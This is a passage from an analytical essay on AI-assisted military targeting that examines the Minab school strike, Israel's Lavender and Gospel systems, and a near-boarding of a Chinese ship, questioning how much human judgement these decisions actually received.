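No official finding is public. Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts usually examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Central Command had also restricted access to interviews with the service members involved, although commanders still launching strikes might have learned from those interviews. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the failures went back years.

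A general from outside Central Command led that investigation and reportedly submitted a report in April. In May, Cooper told Congress that the inquiry was nearly finished but "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, Reuters, 2026). In October, the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The report had apparently still not been released by early December. Nearly everything known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect their own agency, and the full report could change this account.

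### Making Maven check again

Palantir has since upgraded Maven to re-review the underlying intelligence before making recommendations, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg report cited in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026).

The value of checks by Maven will depend on the source it uses. If it uses the database that listed the school as a naval facility, it will repeat the error. To catch the error, it would need a more current source, such as the tool that held the analyst's note, a recent satellite image or a public map. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to examine. This seems a good use of software, because comparing thousands of entries with maps is dull work that people do badly.

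But the commanders in CNN's account already had warnings, and another warning would leave them with the same choice. A stricter design would keep a target off the approval list until someone had looked at a recent image, and would require any commander who waived this to record a reason. This would slow approvals somewhat. If the re-review flagged 300 of 1,000 targets and each took half an hour to resolve, 50 analysts would need three hours.

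### One target every 86 seconds

Critics argue that the pace of the campaign left people no time to judge. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported. The usual evidence is that US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this comes to

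86,400 / 1,000 = 86.4 seconds a target.

The division is correct, but it gives the time per decision only if one person or team made all the decisions one after another, and made them all that day. If either assumption is wrong, the time per decision would be very different.

| Assumed arrangement | Time per target |
|---|---|
| One team, deciding everything on the day | 86 seconds |
| 20 teams working in parallel on the day | 29 minutes |
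| 20 teams, with 800 targets approved before the war | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 20 teams preparing files, one commander approving all of them on the day | 86 seconds for the commander |
| One commander approving all of them beforehand, four hours a day for 30 days | 7 minutes |

Many of the targets were probably approved in advance. The Israeli army said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building target lists before the war. The missiles hit Minab within about two hours of the first attacks, and one of the Post's sources described the building as an approved target. But planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks. If 5,000 hours of work went into a list of 10,000 sites, each site would have received half an hour on average, and some of that work would have been years old.

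Sources differ on what the figure of 1,000 counts. Keating describes it as the number of targets struck, NOTUS as attacks that Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate, and The Decoder as targets the software suggested. Commanders may have rejected some suggestions and struck other targets the software never suggested. By 11 March, the twelfth day, US forces had hit 5,500 targets, an average of one every three minutes or so. The later days may be the harder test of judgement, because an army that has used up its prepared list has to find and approve new targets during the fighting.

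The military could settle the matter with a few facts from its own records:

- when each target joined the list, when an analyst last checked it and when a commander approved it
- how many people could give approval, and whether they approved targets singly or in batches
- how long each of them had the file open, and what dates and warnings it showed
- how many proposed targets they rejected or sent back

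Such records may not exist. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, reports that the US military has said it has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in a given strike.

For Minab, the number of seconds spent reviewing the target probably matters less than critics suppose. If the file held only seven-year-old data, a commander could have studied it for an hour without finding the school, whereas a warning about the data's age would have taken only a moment to notice.

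### Lavender and Gospel

The claim that staff approved targets in seconds originated in the war in Gaza, where it was more about individuals than buildings. Israel's Gospel system proposes buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender helps identify individuals as suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing interviews with intelligence officers, reported that staff had often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender early in the war, although they knew it was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. Some said they spent around 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

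Such a check would catch very few of the errors. If Lavender had confused a fighter with a cousin who used the same phone, the cousin would usually be a man too, so confirming the target's sex would not reveal the mistake.

The Israeli army denied the account. It told the Guardian that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two versions might describe the same software, since a database that collects signs of membership can work as a list of suspects if nobody further examines the people on it. The main disagreement is whether analysts did examine each target independently, which outsiders cannot check without the files.

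Later reporting shifted attention from the officers to their commanders. Kahn and colleagues, citing the Washington Post's reporting from December 2024, think the early claim that approvals took seconds was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. They make this point in a footnote and qualify it with "likely", so it doesn't settle the question. Approvals could still have been quick, since a commander who has decided that 90 per cent is good enough has little reason to give officers time to do better.

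An average error rate can also obscure the choice of where to cut off a target list. Suppose Lavender's list has 1,000 names. The evidence is strong for 800 of them, of which 5 per cent are wrong, and weak for the other 200, of which 30 per cent are wrong. That makes 40 + 60 = 100 errors, or 10 per cent of the list. A commander who dropped the 200 weakest names would avoid 60 of the 100 errors but give up 140 correctly identified fighters.

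The number of bystanders that commanders were willing to kill probably mattered more than misidentification. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on the first day of the war let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. Suppose the army strikes all 1,000 people on the list, killing 100 people by mistaken identity and an average of three bystanders per strike. Perfect software would have prevented those 100 deaths but, if the army still struck as many targets, none of the 3,000 bystander deaths. Spending only 20 seconds checking a target's identity is a serious failing, but a careful officer who spent an hour would still have applied the same limit on civilian deaths.

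### The Chinese ship

People can also rely on AI long before anyone proposes a target. CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the Iran war, believing it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. That belief came from an intelligence report that was "entirely false". In Keating's account of the story, an analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo. Military aircraft were already airborne when someone discovered the mistake, and one source thought it had "almost started a war".

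Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias. It may be, but the public doesn't know how the analyst used the AI or whether they tried to check its answer. The AI could have invented the cargo, or the analyst could have asked a leading question and believed a tentative reply. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that bad officers always left out how uncertain their sources were. She said AI makes it easier for them to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

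Everyone who read the report before the aircraft took off also missed the mistake. They may have treated it as human intelligence because it was a confident document from a colleague, with no sign that software had supplied the central fact. A label could help if it identified the sentence that came from the software. A general notice that the analyst had used AI would soon be on every report, and readers might stop noticing it.

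Even a correct report would not have settled what to do. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that, under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser considers whether it should. The policy adviser's question is especially serious when the decision is whether to board a Chinese ship. Suppose commanders think that boarding an innocent ship would be 50 times worse than letting a real shipment pass. By the rule for the captain and the airliner, they should act only if they are more than 50/51 sure, or about 98 per cent. A single analyst's report would rarely justify that much confidence, and a cargo ship is slow enough for somebody to look for a second source.

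### Which judgement was missing

The three cases went wrong in different places, as far as the reporting shows.

| | Minab | Gaza | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checking the data** | Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings | Officers allegedly spent seconds, which the army denies | Readers accepted a false report until aircraft were in the air |
| **Identifying the target** | Staff took a school for a military site | About one person in ten was allegedly misidentified | The analyst was wrong about the cargo |
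| **Weighing harm** | Probably never considered for the pupils, as the file showed no school | Commanders reportedly accepted up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike | Unknown |
| **Setting the threshold** | Commanders accepted old data to save time | Commanders accepted a known rate of error | Unknown, but one false report was enough to start the operation |

Better data and software could reduce identification errors. A current map would probably have saved the school, but it would have done little to protect the bystanders in Gaza, because the commanders had foreseen and allowed their deaths.

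The judgements also depend on one another. The naval base beside the school may well have been a lawful target, but its attackers had to weigh the harm to any civilians nearby. A planner who used the same outdated record to target the correct building would have counted no children next door, so the proportionality assessment would have been wrong even if the missile had hit that building.
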